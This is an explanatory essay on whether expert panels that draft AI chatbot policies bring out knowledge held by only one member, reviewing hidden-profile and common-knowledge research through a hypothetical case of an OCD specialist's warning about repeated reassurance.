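# Do expert panels bring out what each member alone knows about AI risks?

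## Expert panels, AI policies and knowledge that only one member holds

An AI behaviour policy is a written set of rules and guidelines for how an AI model should respond to its users. The companies that build chatbots write most of these policies themselves, but they also ask outside experts, often in small groups, to help with subjects such as mental health and law. A group is useful because each member knows things the others do not. But since 1985, psychologists have found that groups spend much of their discussion on what everyone already knows, and that a fact only one member knows often doesn't affect the decision. How far this applies to experts who write rules for AI models is an open question.

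In a hypothetical case, three clinicians have an hour to draft a rule for a chatbot. In their sample conversation, a frightened man asks whether he could have caught HIV from touching a door handle. Two of the clinicians want the chatbot to tell him warmly that he is safe, which is a good answer for most frightened people. The third treats obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which people have intrusive fears and perform rituals to calm them. She knows that asking for reassurance can be one of these rituals. The answer calms him for a while, but the doubt comes back and he asks again. Her colleagues have never encountered this problem. If she doesn't raise it, or raises it once and nobody responds, the panel will write a rule that has the chatbot reassure him as often as he asks.

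The danger of reassurance from other people is well known. Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026), in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, cite evidence that symptoms often worsen, and treatment often works less well, when relatives keep answering a patient's requests for reassurance. In the standard treatment, exposure and response prevention, patients face what they fear without performing the ritual, and so learn that the feared outcome does not happen. Reassurance ends the uncertainty before they can learn this. Relatives eventually tire of the question, but a chatbot will answer it at any hour, however it is worded. Zaboski and colleagues point out, though, that no study has yet tested whether reassurance from an AI model interferes with this learning.

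Her colleagues would have some grounds for doubt, too. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had one language model play vulnerable users in 810 conversations with nine chatbots and another score the chatbots' replies for risk. The scores were highest for simulated users with psychosis or mania and lowest for those with OCD, and they were also low when the user mainly wanted reassurance. These results are a reason not to put her warning at the top of the list. They are weaker evidence against the warning itself, because no conversation ran past ten turns and the harm she has in mind builds up over many rounds of asking. The broader finding supports her concern, since risk peaked where otherwise supportive replies reinforced the psychological mechanism behind a user's vulnerability.

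### How a policy reaches a model

*PolicyPad* (Feng, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), a study of software for drafting AI policies, treats rules, guidelines and more general aims as parts of a policy. Two of the best-known policies are public. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) consists mostly of direct instructions to the model. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and Anthropic supplements it with narrower guidelines on matters such as medical advice. These documents have no effect until somebody gives them to a model or uses them in training or testing.

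The quickest way to pass such knowledge to a model is the system prompt, a text that the model receives before the user's first message. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) contains the prompt for its consumer app as of 1 September. Under its rules, Claude may validate a person's emotions but not false beliefs, and should make no categorical promises about the confidentiality of crisis helplines, because practice varies. Claude should also direct people with eating disorders to the National Alliance for Eating Disorders rather than NEDA, an older helpline that has permanently closed. One member of a panel may know that a helpline has closed when the others do not. The prompt's section on users' wellbeing has no rule about repeated requests for reassurance, though Anthropic may address this in training.

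Training takes longer, but its effects stay with the model whatever the prompt. Claude models use Anthropic's constitution to produce sample conversations, suitable responses and rankings of possible responses, all of which Anthropic can use to train later models. Anthropic also uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for appropriate answers. For conversations about suicide and self-harm, in-house experts help decide which behaviour is appropriate, according to Anthropic's account of how it protects users.

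A policy can also guide human or automated graders. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe how OpenAI tests its models on 596 short prompts covering 225 clauses of the Model Spec. An automated grader receives the whole Spec, the conversation with the model's reply, and a short note on what compliance means in that case. It scores the reply five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and the reply passes if the median score is 6 or 7. In March 2026 the pass rate was 72% for GPT-4o, an older model, and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

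Developers could write all these rules alone, and mostly do. Feng and colleagues argue that without expert input the results tend to be insular and can miss important safety concerns. Axios (2026) reported in *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* that Anthropic worked on its constitution with outside experts in areas where models pose higher risks. For conversations about suicide, Anthropic has turned to the International Association for Suicide Prevention, which is bringing together clinicians, researchers and people who have lived through suicidal thoughts. OpenAI has had clinicians draft rules together. *Policy Prototyping for LLMs* (Feng, Cheong and colleagues, 2024) quotes one of them as saying that colleagues had raised things that "just never occurred to me". That remark is the best argument for a panel because it shows that members share some of what they know individually,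 though it doesn't show how much they leave unsaid.

### Shared and unshared information

In research on groups, shared information means the facts that every member knows before the discussion starts, and unshared information means the facts that only one member knows at that point. These labels don't change during the discussion, so a fact that only the OCD specialist knew beforehand still counts as unshared after the specialist announces it to the room.

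A hidden profile is a group task in which each member's own facts favour a worse option, and only the pooled facts reveal the best one. Suppose the three clinicians must choose between a rule to reassure freely and a rule to reassure once. All three know the same two facts in favour of reassuring freely, and each also knows a different fact in favour of reassuring once. Each clinician therefore has two facts against one, and a vote before discussion would be unanimous for reassuring freely. But if they pool their facts and weigh them equally, there are three facts for reassuring once and two for reassuring freely. Garold Stasser and William Titus designed the first experiment of this kind around a student election.

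In the common-knowledge effect, the more members knew a fact before discussion, the more it influences the group's judgment. A fact that few members knew can therefore come up in discussion and still have little influence.

The OCD specialist can already see which rule is better, so her story is not strictly a hidden profile. Her difficulty is convincing two people who have never seen the problem. Real panels probably face both situations, and an observer can't tell the two apart without a record of what each member knew at the start.

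### Six stages between an expert and a model's reply

Her warning has to pass through six stages before it can help the frightened man, and it can be lost in a different way at each one.

1. The expert recalls it. Nobody can list everything they know on request, so something has to bring the point to mind. Panels often work from scenarios, which are sample conversations between a user and a model, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of scenarios can steer the discussion. If no scenario shows a user who asks the same question five times, she may not think of her warning at all.

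2. She says it. She has to find it worth the group's time and get a turn to speak. Much depends here on the facilitator, the person or program that runs the discussion without deciding the matter.

3. The others take it up. They might ask her what she means, or try the idea on another scenario. Or they might nod and go back to the tone of the opening sentence.

4. Someone writes it down. A note such as "take care with anxious users" keeps the topic and drops the mechanism, and neither a model nor a grader could work out from it that the tenth reassurance is worse than the first.

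5. It survives merging and voting. In OpenAI's workshops, Feng and colleagues saw clinicians go through proposed rules in a shared spreadsheet, merge similar ones and vote. A rule about repeated reassurance could easily disappear into a general rule about warmth, and in a vote its author might be the only person who sees the need for it. Editing by the developer carries the same risk. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes much of the writing as translation, in which existing work becomes simpler and more consistent. OpenAI's aim is to do this without losing the intent, but a rare exception is a natural thing to simplify away.

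6. The model acts on it. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, partly because no training can cover every situation. Reassurance is an especially awkward case, because the model first has to recognise that the question is a ritual. ADAA, the Anxiety and Depression Association of America, tells clinicians that chatbots lack this understanding of a user's condition, and that a reply which helps one person may be risky for another.

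The stages don't always happen in order. An expert can type a rule into a shared document without mentioning it aloud, and a colleague who reads the draft a week later may restore something that the discussion dropped. The stages still matter for fixing the process. A fairer vote won't recover a warning that nobody voiced, because a remedy works only at the stage where the knowledge is lost.

Small losses also multiply. If, hypothetically, a point had a nine-in-ten chance of getting through each stage, about 59% of points would reach the final policy (0.9 to the fifth power) and about 53% would show up in the model's behaviour. Estimating the real figures would require a record of single-source items, meaning the risks, facts or proposed rules that only one panel member wrote down before discussion. The survival rate is the share of items known before discussion that reach the final policy.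 Even a careful record would miss anything the experts forgot to list. Feng and colleagues closely observed clinicians and lawyers drafting policies but did not collect such lists, so nobody can calculate a survival rate from their results.

The target should not be 100% either, because some of what a single expert believes is wrong, and some is true but too minor for a policy that people have to read. A panel can reasonably hear the warning about reassurance, look at the evidence and decide that psychosis deserves the space, but it fails if it drops the warning without weighing it.

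### A fact, a skill or an outlook

"What only she knows" can mean quite different things, and the OCD specialist has at least three of them.

She has a fact: reassurance can feed the disorder. She can put it in one sentence, and her colleagues can look it up.

After years of practice, she may also be able to tell from the wording of a third message whether a man is worried or is performing a ritual, without being able to explain how. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) note in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* that AI developers came to rely on human ratings because people can often recognise a good output when they could not write a formula for one, and that qualities such as warmth are hard to reduce to a rating scale. One of the lawyers whom Feng and colleagues recruited said that it is sometimes hard "to put your thoughts into words". Because a skill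 like this tends to be hard to describe, it may come across better if the expert corrects a sample reply than if she tries to state a rule. OpenAI does not expect everything that matters about a model's behaviour to be reducible to explicit rules.

She also has a professional outlook. She may believe that discomfort is part of recovery and that a good helper sometimes leaves a patient in doubt. A colleague who thinks the first duty is to keep a distressed person talking can understand this view and still reject it. Jafari and colleagues asked three psychiatrists to grade the same AI responses separately and traced their disagreements to coherent but incompatible approaches: one put safety first, one put engagement with the user first, and one gave most weight to culture. More discussion might clarify such differences without removing them. Whether a panel loses anything by outvoting an outlook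 depends on whose approach ought to govern the model, which cannot be settled by pooling facts.

The classic experiments test only how groups share facts. The experimenter writes the facts, hands them out and decides in advance which option they support, so participants need no clinical skill to pass them on and have no school of thought to defend. The results therefore apply most directly to whether the specialist gives her one-sentence warning and whether the others take it up. They apply much less to her skill at recognising a ritual or her views on discomfort. The experiments also end with the group's decision, so they don't cover what happens when someone later edits the policy or trains a model on it.

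## The 1985 student election experiment: why unshared facts go unsaid

Stasser and Titus (1985, *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*) asked psychology students at Miami University in Ohio to read about three invented candidates for student body president and then agree, in groups of four, on the best one. There were 16 facts about each candidate, such as his grades, his hobbies and his views on dormitory visiting hours. Separate raters had already judged which facts were positive, neutral or negative. Candidate A had eight positive facts, four neutral and four negative, while B and C each had four positive, eight neutral and four negative. A was therefore the best choice on the evidence, though Stasser and Titus avoid calling him the correct one because judgments like this usually have no agreed standard of correctness.

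In some groups every member read all 16 facts about every candidate. In the rest, each member read ten facts per candidate, eight that all four members had and two that nobody else in the group had. The group still held every fact between them, but the split hid most of A's strengths from each member, who got all four of his negative facts and only two of his eight positive ones.

Stasser and Titus tried two versions of the split. In the consensus version, each member also saw all of B's positive facts and only one of his four negative ones, so that B would look best to everybody. In the conflict version, two members got sheets that favoured B and the other two got sheets that favoured C. Stasser and Titus thought this disagreement might force a more thorough discussion and so help A.

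The students noted their preferences privately, handed back their sheets and wrote down what they could remember. Then they met, having been told in the instructions that other members might have facts they lacked.

| | All facts shared | Facts split, consensus on B | Facts split, conflict between B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members who preferred A before discussion | 67% | 25% | 21% |
| Members who preferred A after discussion | 85% | 20% | 17% |
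| Groups that chose A | 83% of 18 | 24% of 21 | 12% of 17 |

Across the two split versions, 7 of 38 groups (18%) chose A. Discussion made matters slightly worse in the consensus version, where support for B rose from 61% of members beforehand to 75% afterwards. Disagreement didn't help either, as the conflict groups chose A even less often than the consensus groups, though the difference was too small to be good evidence of a real effect.

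The candidate with the most support at the start usually won. In 47 of the 56 groups that reached a decision, one candidate began with more supporters than any other, and 43 of those groups chose that candidate. In 25 groups, three members agreed at the start and one disagreed, and the lone member's candidate never won. All seven groups that chose A despite the split facts had at least two members who already favoured him. These results are discouraging for someone like the OCD specialist, who starts out alone.

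Stasser and Titus inferred what the groups had talked about from what members remembered. If members of the split groups had pooled their facts, they should have remembered more of the winner's bad points after the meeting, since those were largely the facts that only one person had. Their recall of his bad points did not rise significantly, but their recall of his good points did, although most of them had read those before the meeting. This evidence is indirect, because a member can hear a fact and forget it. But Larson, Foster-Fishman and Keys (1994), in *Information sharing in decision-making groups*, looked at the discussions themselves and found that groups of three discussed much more of their shared than their unshared information.

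### How to hide the better option

A group can still choose the better option when each member knows only some of the facts. Stasser and Titus show this with a smaller example, in which three people choose between A and B. There are seven facts for A and four for B, all equally convincing. If everyone knows all 11, everyone prefers A. If the facts are spread evenly, each person might know three for A and two for B, and everyone still prefers A. Even if all three know the four facts for B, they still narrowly prefer A as long as each also knows five of the seven facts for A.

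To create a hidden profile, the experimenter distributes the facts unevenly. All three people know the four facts for B, but they share only one of the seven facts for A. The experimenter divides the other six among them, two each. Each person therefore knows three facts for A and four for B, and a vote would be unanimous for B. Each would need to hear only two of the four facts for A that the others hold to see A ahead by five to four.

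We don't know how often a real expert panel's knowledge is distributed this way, and it may be rare. But a panel writing an AI policy isn't choosing between candidates, and it can leave out something important without making a wrong choice. The three clinicians might be right about warmth in general and still omit the exception for OCD. This would count as a success in an experiment that scores only the final choice. The election experiment may therefore overstate how often split knowledge leads a panel to the wrong option, and it provides little evidence of how many useful exceptions panels leave out.

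### The arithmetic of being the only one who knows

Stasser and Titus explain their results with the biased sampling model. A discussion is a sample of what the members know, and the sample is biased in two ways. Members tend to bring up facts that support the option they already prefer. A fact is also more likely to be mentioned when more members know it, because any of them could bring it up.

Chance alone can bias a discussion towards widely known facts, even if no member hides anything or looks down on unfamiliar facts. Suppose that each member who knows a fact mentions it with probability p, independently of the others. If n members know it, the probability that none of them mentions it is (1 − p)^n, so it comes up with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.3, a fact known to all four members of a group has a 76% chance of coming up (1 − 0.7^4), while a fact known to only one member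 has a 30% chance.

| Members who know the fact | Chance it comes up if p = 0.1 | if p = 0.3 | if p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| 2 | 19% | 51% | 84% |
| 4 | 34% | 76% | 97% |
| 9 | 61% | 96% | over 99% |

This is enough to reverse the balance of facts in the example with seven for A and four for B. In a group of three with p = 0.3, each shared fact has a 66% chance of coming up. On average, the group hears 2.6 of the four facts for B and 2.5 of the seven for A. It would hear more facts for A, the better option, only if p were above about 0.38.

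The gap is wider in a panel of nine. A fact that all nine members know has a 96% chance of coming up, while a fact that one member knows still has a 30% chance. Even 30% is probably too high, because nine people have to share the same hour. If each of them speaks for four-ninths as long as in a panel of four, and p, the chance that a member mentions a fact they know, falls in proportion, to about 0.13, then a fact known to everyone has a 72% chance of coming up and a fact known to one person has a 13% chance. Suppose too that each member brings two facts that nobody else has. On average, the panel of four would hear 2.4 of its eight unshared facts, and the panel of nine would hear 2.4 of its 18. On these assumptions, a developer that recruits five more experts gets no more unshared facts out of the meeting.

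Typing avoids some of this, because people don't have to wait for their turn. Tausczik and Huang gave a hidden profile to online discussion groups of between 4 and 32 people and found that larger groups tended to share more facts but had more trouble clearing up misunderstandings. People in medium-sized groups performed best.

These percentages illustrate the mechanism, but several of the assumptions behind them are doubtful. Some facts are more memorable than others. If half are memorable (p = 0.5) and half are dull (p = 0.1), the average is still 0.3, but a fact known to all four members comes up 64% of the time instead of 76%, because everyone tends to skip the same dull ones. Members also aren't independent, since one person's remark can remind another of something or change the subject before she can speak. The formula also counts a single passing mention as a success, whether or not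 the others take it into account.

For expert panels, the most doubtful assumption is that p is the same for shared and unshared facts. A clinician who knows that the developer invited her for her experience with OCD has a good reason to bring it up, and her p might be 0.8. Her fact also supports the rule she wants, so the bias towards preferred options makes her more likely to mention it. In a true hidden profile, by contrast, each member's unshared facts tend to count against the option she currently favours, so the only person who could mention them has little motive to do so.

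Some evidence suggests that groups do worse when members state their preferences early. *'I've Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!'* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reviews work by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt in which 40% of face-to-face groups solved a hidden profile when they exchanged facts before preferences, compared with 7% when they started with preferences. A panel that opens by asking everyone which draft rule they like best may be making the same mistake.

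### Two meta-analyses

In 2012, Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined the results of 65 of these experiments. According to Nicholson and colleagues' summary, groups that brought out more of their unshared information made better decisions, with a correlation of 0.56 (0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The share of discussion devoted to unshared information was less closely related to decision quality, with a correlation of 0.25. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had found much the same in groups of three, where only the amount of unshared information discussed affected decision quality. So a panel can probably repeat what everybody knows without much harm, as long as it leaves time for unshared information.

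Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch (2009), in *Information Sharing and Team Performance*, analyzed a broader set of 72 studies covering 4,795 groups. They found a correlation of 0.42 between sharing information and team performance. The correlation was 0.50 in studies of whether groups discussed unshared facts, and 0.32 in studies of how openly teams communicated in general. An open and friendly panel may therefore still fail to discuss its unshared facts.

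They also measured the bias toward shared facts. If groups spent equal time on shared and unshared facts, the correlation between the type of fact and the time spent on it would be about zero. Across 23 studies it was 0.69, a gap of almost 1.4 standard deviations. For judgment tasks, where nobody can demonstrate the right answer, it was 0.86, though that figure comes from only four studies. Writing rules for a chatbot is much closer to a judgment task than to a puzzle with a solution.

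Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch point out that the teams with the most to gain from sharing did less of it. Teams shared more when their members were similar to each other, and much more when a larger proportion of them could have reached the right answer alone. This is also a reason to be cautious about the headline correlations. If groups in which several people already know the answer both talk more freely and decide better, some of the link between sharing and performance is not an effect of sharing.

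Sharing all the facts isn't always enough, either. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) found that people hardly ever solved hidden profiles even after reading a discussion that included every fact.

### Forgetting, and mistakes that nobody can correct

Lightle, Kagel and Arkes doubted that poor discussion was the main cause. In the original experiment, the students could reasonably disagree about what makes a good president, and they gained or lost nothing by their choice. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* (Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, 2009) removed both problems. The sheets only rated candidates as positive, neutral or negative on 16 characteristics, and students earned $1 for each positive rating of the candidate their group chose and lost 50 cents for each negative one. These changes aligned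 the students' preferences. Before discussion in the consensus rounds, 90% favoured the inferior candidate as planned, compared with 61% in 1985.

Working from memory, 2 of 18 groups of students found the best candidate, which is worse than guessing. The same students then played two rounds in which they took their information sheets into the discussion, and all 12 groups found the best candidate. Practice is an unlikely explanation for the improvement, even though the rounds with sheets came last, because both successes from memory came in the first round.

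The students had remembered only 33% of what they read. To see whether this was enough for a group to identify the best candidate, Lightle and colleagues used the sampling formula, with p now standing for the chance that a member remembers a given fact. They assumed that members mention everything they remember. The chance that at least one of the four members remembers a shared fact is then s = 1 − (1 − p)^4. In the consensus rounds, the best candidate had eight unshared positive ratings and four shared negative ones, so his expected score in dollars was 8p − 2s. His rival had four shared positive ratings and four unshared negative ones, for an expected score of 4s − 2p. The best candidate has the higher expected score only if p is above 0.58. At 0.33, the group was likely to fail even if its members mentioned everything they remembered.

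A second experiment made the task easier, with seven characteristics per candidate instead of 16. Students now remembered 85% of their facts correctly. If the groups had used everything their members remembered, they should have chosen the best candidate 78% of the time. They chose that candidate in 14 of 40 decisions, or 35%.

Lightle and colleagues traced much of this shortfall to memory mistakes. Students misremembered about 13% of the facts, for example by writing down a positive rating as negative. When the fact was shared, somebody else usually noticed, and groups corrected 124 of 141 such mistakes. When the fact was unshared, nobody else could know that it was wrong. In a hidden profile the shared facts favour the inferior candidate, so the corrections help him rather than the best candidate. They estimate that the success rate would have been 67% if groups had corrected unshared facts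 as reliably as shared ones. Groups may also have a good reason to talk so much about what everybody knows, since it could help them sort out whose memory is right.

They conclude that groups fail mainly because of how the task is built, and that there is little wrong with how they share information. The part about mistakes is convincing. The part about sharing is less convincing, because every student had a checklist of all the characteristics to fill in during the discussion. A checklist prompts people to report each thing they remember, which they may not do in an ordinary conversation. A panel on mental health has no such list, so no row marked "reassurance" would prompt its OCD specialist to bring it up. The experiment is good evidence that groups share well when something prompts them fact by fact, but much weaker evidence about what they do unprompted.

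Memory also works differently for experts. The students forgot sheets they had studied for two or three minutes, whereas a clinician with 20 years of practice mainly needs a reminder of the relevant point. Written notes should help with that, and they take almost no effort.

Mistakes that nobody can correct are probably a more serious problem for real panels than for students. If the specialist overstates the evidence on reassurance, neither of her colleagues can notice during the meeting. Lightle and colleagues suggest having some overlap in what people know. A second OCD specialist could catch the error and, at p = 0.3, would also raise the chance that the warning comes up from 30% to 51%. However, she would take a seat that could have gone to someone who knows about eating disorders or psychosis.

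### Experiments since 2020

Most of the earlier participants were undergraduates, but *Quality of group decisions by board members* (Coffeng, Van Steenbergen and colleagues, 2021) tested 141 paid board members of Dutch non-profit organisations. In groups of three, they chose between three candidates for a management job. The best candidate had seven positive and three negative characteristics, and the others had four positive and six negative. Each member's sheet listed only some of these, showing three positive and three negative for the best candidate, and four positive and two negative for the others. Eight other board members, working alone with the full profiles, had all picked the best candidate.

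Five of the 47 groups failed to agree. Of the remaining 42, eight (19%) chose the best candidate, almost exactly the rate of the split groups in 1985. In 35 groups, at least two members had agreed from the start, and 29 of those groups went with that initial majority. The board members were fairly confident that they had chosen well, but their confidence was not significantly related to whether they had. Half of the groups used a structured discussion procedure, which did not measurably improve their choices.

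Boardroom experience evidently does little to prevent this failure. But Coffeng and colleagues took away the sheets and allowed no notes, so forgetting could explain much of the failure, as it did for Lightle's students. The instructor also didn't tell participants that their sheets differed. Members of an expert panel know they have different specialities, and this alone might make them ask each other more questions.

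Panel members may also have different interests. In *Intergroup Competition Mitigates Effects of Reward Structure on Preference-Consistency Bias*, De Dreu, de Wilde and Ten Velden (2021) had 103 groups of three select an airline pilot. Some groups split a bonus equally if the group chose correctly, while in others only the members whose own final choice was correct received the bonus. When groups were not competing, those with individual rewards leaned more towards facts that supported their existing preferences and made poorer decisions. Competition with another group removed this disadvantage. Experts who represent a profession or an organisation on a panel might have something like individual rewards if they care about being seen to defend a position.

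How a group meets may matter too. *Zooming in and Zoning out*, a study of classroom teams choosing a planet for humans to colonise, found that deliberating remotely made their decisions worse.

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) report the most recent figures in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*. They mainly studied whether an AI facilitator helps, but 46 of their online groups had no facilitator. In each group, three strangers used text chat to choose the best of three candidates for a faculty job, and they received a bonus only if all three picked the right one. All three did so in 15 of the 46 groups (33%). This is better than in 1985, but the two tasks differ in too many ways to conclude that groups have improved.

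Córdova and colleagues also read the chats and counted the facts. Each group held six unshared facts about the best candidate, two per member, and mentioned 1.7 of them on average. That is 28%, close to the p of 0.3 in the worked example. The participants were strangers who had just read their facts and had no professional stake in them, so a specialist on a policy panel may well share hers more often. But she would have to share them about three times as often as the participants did before a developer could count on hearing most of what she alone knows.

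## Judging students' grades: why a fact known to one member counts for less

The OCD specialist may voice her warning and still not change the rule. Gigone and Hastie (1993), in *The Common Knowledge Effect*, compared how much a fact affects a group's judgment when one member knows it and when every member does. Groups of three estimated students' grades on a course from short descriptions of the students. Each member made an estimate alone, and then the three agreed on one. Some facts were given to all three members and others to only one.

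Grades make it possible to measure how much a fact influences a group. For example, if groups give lower grades to students who miss classes than to otherwise similar students who attend, the gap measures the influence of attendance. Facts that all three members had known influenced the group's grade more than facts that only one had known, and the members were not aware of this.

Gigone and Hastie then controlled for the estimates that members had made alone. In effect, they compared groups whose members had started from the same estimates, and found that how many members had known a given fact no longer mattered. Widely known facts had more influence because they had already shaped more people's opinions before anyone spoke.

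Suppose, using invented numbers, that knowing about a student's poor attendance lowers a member's estimate by 0.6 grade points, and that a three-member group simply averages its members' estimates. If all three know about the attendance, the group's grade falls by 0.6. If only one knows, it falls by 0.2, a third as much, whether or not that member mentioned it.

If discussion does change minds, some share d of the fact's effect passes to each colleague who hears the fact for the first time. If k of the three members knew the fact beforehand, the group's grade falls by 0.6 × (k + d(3 − k)) / 3. For a fact that one member knew, the fall is 0.2 if d is 0, 0.4 if d is one half, and 0.6 if d is 1. With a large d, unshared facts would have affected the group's grade beyond their effect on the members' first estimates. Gigone and Hastie found no sign of this, so d was probably small. Their groups'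 grades were also no more accurate than the average of the members' own estimates, which can be calculated without a meeting.

Myers (2009) objects in *Information Sharing in Small Group Deliberation* that the students may not all have wanted the correct grade. Some might have preferred generous grades and others strict ones, and a member who wanted a generous grade and alone knew about poor attendance had a reason to keep quiet. Gigone and Hastie did not measure these preferences, so some of what looks like a common-knowledge effect could be deliberate silence.

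The three clinicians can add an exception for people who keep asking for reassurance, so their rule for the chatbot doesn't have to be an average of their views. The exception gives the specialist's fact its full weight where it matters. If they bargain instead, they might settle on reassuring people three times, a number that nobody's evidence supports.

### Why people can hear a fact and not use it

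People judge new facts in light of the opinion they already hold, which psychologists call the individual preference effect. Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, tested it without any group discussion. Students chose between three candidates for a professorship using three one-page lists. Each list favoured a weaker candidate, but together they favoured the best one. Some students read one list, named a preference and then received the other two. Of these students, 25% ended up choosing the best candidate, compared with 78% of those who received all three lists at once and made no early choice.

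Both sets of students had the same facts on paper, so neither poor discussion nor the forgetting that Lightle and colleagues found can explain the gap. The samples were small (16 and 18 students), but the difference is too large to attribute to chance. The gap also limits what better discussion could achieve. If each member of a group of three has a 25% chance of seeing the answer, and anyone who sees it always convinces the others, 58% of groups will succeed (1 − 0.75³) and the other 42% will fail even after sharing every fact.

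Faulmüller and colleagues suggest that people readily accept a fact that fits their view but look harder at one that doesn't, so they find more wrong with it. A clinician who has comforted hundreds of worried patients will quickly think of objections to the warning about reassurance. Some of those objections may be good, so discounting the warning isn't necessarily stubbornness.

Groups can also negotiate over opinions instead of discussing facts. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, describe a group that stopped once its members found they all preferred the same candidate, without mentioning a single fact. Few groups do this, but about 90% of group discussions start with members stating their preferences, according to Rothmund, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2011), in *Effects of Consensus Information and Task Demonstrability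 on Preference-Consistent Information Evaluation*.

Repeating facts that others know may also bring social rewards. Listeners can confirm these facts, and people tend to see confirmed facts as more accurate and relevant. Wittenbaum, Hubbell and Zuckerman argued in 1999 that speakers seem more competent when they say what others already know, and that listeners feel more competent for having known it. They called this mutual enhancement. It could lead a panel back to facts its members already share, even if nobody has a stake in the decision.

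A person's own first opinion seems to affect the final choice more than confirmation does. In another experiment by Faulmüller and colleagues, students read an invented discussion in which other members confirmed facts that favoured candidate B. Yet students who had first preferred candidate C were as likely to stick with their choice as those who had first preferred B (58% in both groups).

### Does discussing more unshared facts help?

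Evidence conflicts on whether discussing more unshared facts affects a group's decision or whether the members' first opinions settle it. In an experiment by Winquist and Larson, groups of three had to decide which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. Discussing unshared information improved their decisions, but the members' first preferences also mattered. Winquist and Larson therefore proposed a dual-process model, in which a group both combines its members' opinions and learns from the facts they exchange.

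A year later, the same two researchers and two colleagues found no such benefit. In *The role of information exchange in predicting group accuracy* (Lavery, Franz and colleagues, 1999), 39 groups of three judged how likely each of 36 fictional high school dropouts was to return to school. Groups that discussed more unshared information were no more accurate on the hidden-profile cases. A group's accuracy depended on how accurate its members had been beforehand, and discussion mainly turned three opinions into one.

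The tasks may explain the difference. With nine facts about each of 36 dropouts, a group has 324 facts to discuss, and it is quicker to average three numbers. Groups could also average their numbers in Gigone and Hastie's grading task. But people who disagree about which of two professors won a nomination have nothing to average, so they have to give reasons. If this is right, a panel that scores a long series of chatbot replies will use less of its members' unshared knowledge than a panel that argues over a single rule. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

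Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2011), in *Process gains in group decision making*, found that groups did better than their members had done alone, though not as well as they could have done without the harmful effects of working in a group. They attribute the shortfall to groups exchanging too little information overall, rather than to a bias towards shared information. A panel's facilitator can correct such a bias by steering the discussion towards what only one member knows, but if the panel is saying too little overall, a longer meeting might do as much good. However, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt call their data preliminary, and Schulz-Hardt and colleagues had pointed out five years earlier that some experiments got groups to discuss more without improving their decisions.

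### When unshared facts count for more

Real disagreement among members helps. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues gave students part of the evidence on four candidates for an airline pilot job and asked each for a favourite. They used the answers to form groups of three whose members either agreed or disagreed from the start. They told every group that one candidate was clearly the best.

| Members' preferences before discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
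|---|---|
| All preferred the same weaker candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, and nobody preferred the best candidate | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one preferred the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| All facts shared | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Disagreement helped even when every member was wrong. Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that agreed. Groups that disagreed were almost as likely to bring up shared facts first, but they returned to shared and unshared facts more evenly.

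Stasser and Titus looked for this benefit in 1985 but didn't find it, possibly because their split sheets produced the intended pattern of preferences in at most 15 of 57 groups. The newer result is also much more encouraging for the OCD specialist, who is like a lone member favoring the best candidate. Such members never prevailed in the 1985 study, but in the pilot experiment they faced at most two opponents, and everyone knew that a right answer existed.

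Believing that a task has a provable answer may itself be important. In 1992, Stasser and Stewart gave groups a murder mystery. According to Rothmund and colleagues, groups that thought the case had a provable answer discussed more of the unshared facts that contradicted their preferences, and made better decisions, than groups that thought it was a matter of judgment. Myers cites the same experiment as evidence that the common-knowledge effect persists whether or not a task has a clear answer. Both accounts can be true if the belief reduces the effect without removing it.

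Rothmund and colleagues tested how believing that a question has a provable answer affects the way people judge facts. They asked 120 students to choose between two applicants for a job at a travel agency, telling some that one applicant was provably better and others that the choice was a matter of taste. The students then read what they believed were their fellow members' information sheets. Those who expected a provable answer judged contrary facts more fairly, but only if they had not heard what the other members preferred. Expecting a provable answer did not improve their final choices.

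Students chose worse when they heard that others agreed with them. Only 22% of those who believed they were in the majority chose the better applicant, compared with 53% of those who heard nothing about the others' preferences. Students who believed they were in the minority did about as well as those who heard nothing, with 56% choosing the better applicant, but some of them may have just followed the supposed majority, which always favoured that applicant.

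It may also help if members know each other. *Group Composition and Decision Making* reports another experiment with the murder mystery. When everybody had all the clues, groups of strangers did best, but when the clues were split, groups did better if at least two members already knew each other. Strangers tended to add up their opinions, while people who knew each other pooled their information.

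The evidence on conflicting interests is mixed. Myers (2018), in *Political Deliberation, Interest Conflict, and the Common Knowledge Effect*, paid students $10 each if their group of three chose the correct option, and $5 if it chose the option Myers had assigned them to favour. The groups had two useful facts, and in some groups only one member knew the second. This made almost no difference. When both facts favoured the same option, members put its chance of being correct at 68% if one person had known the second fact and 69% if everyone had. Myers also found no effect at a public meeting on school budget cuts, where 80 residents rated arguments from their briefing packs, but many of them had probably met those arguments before.

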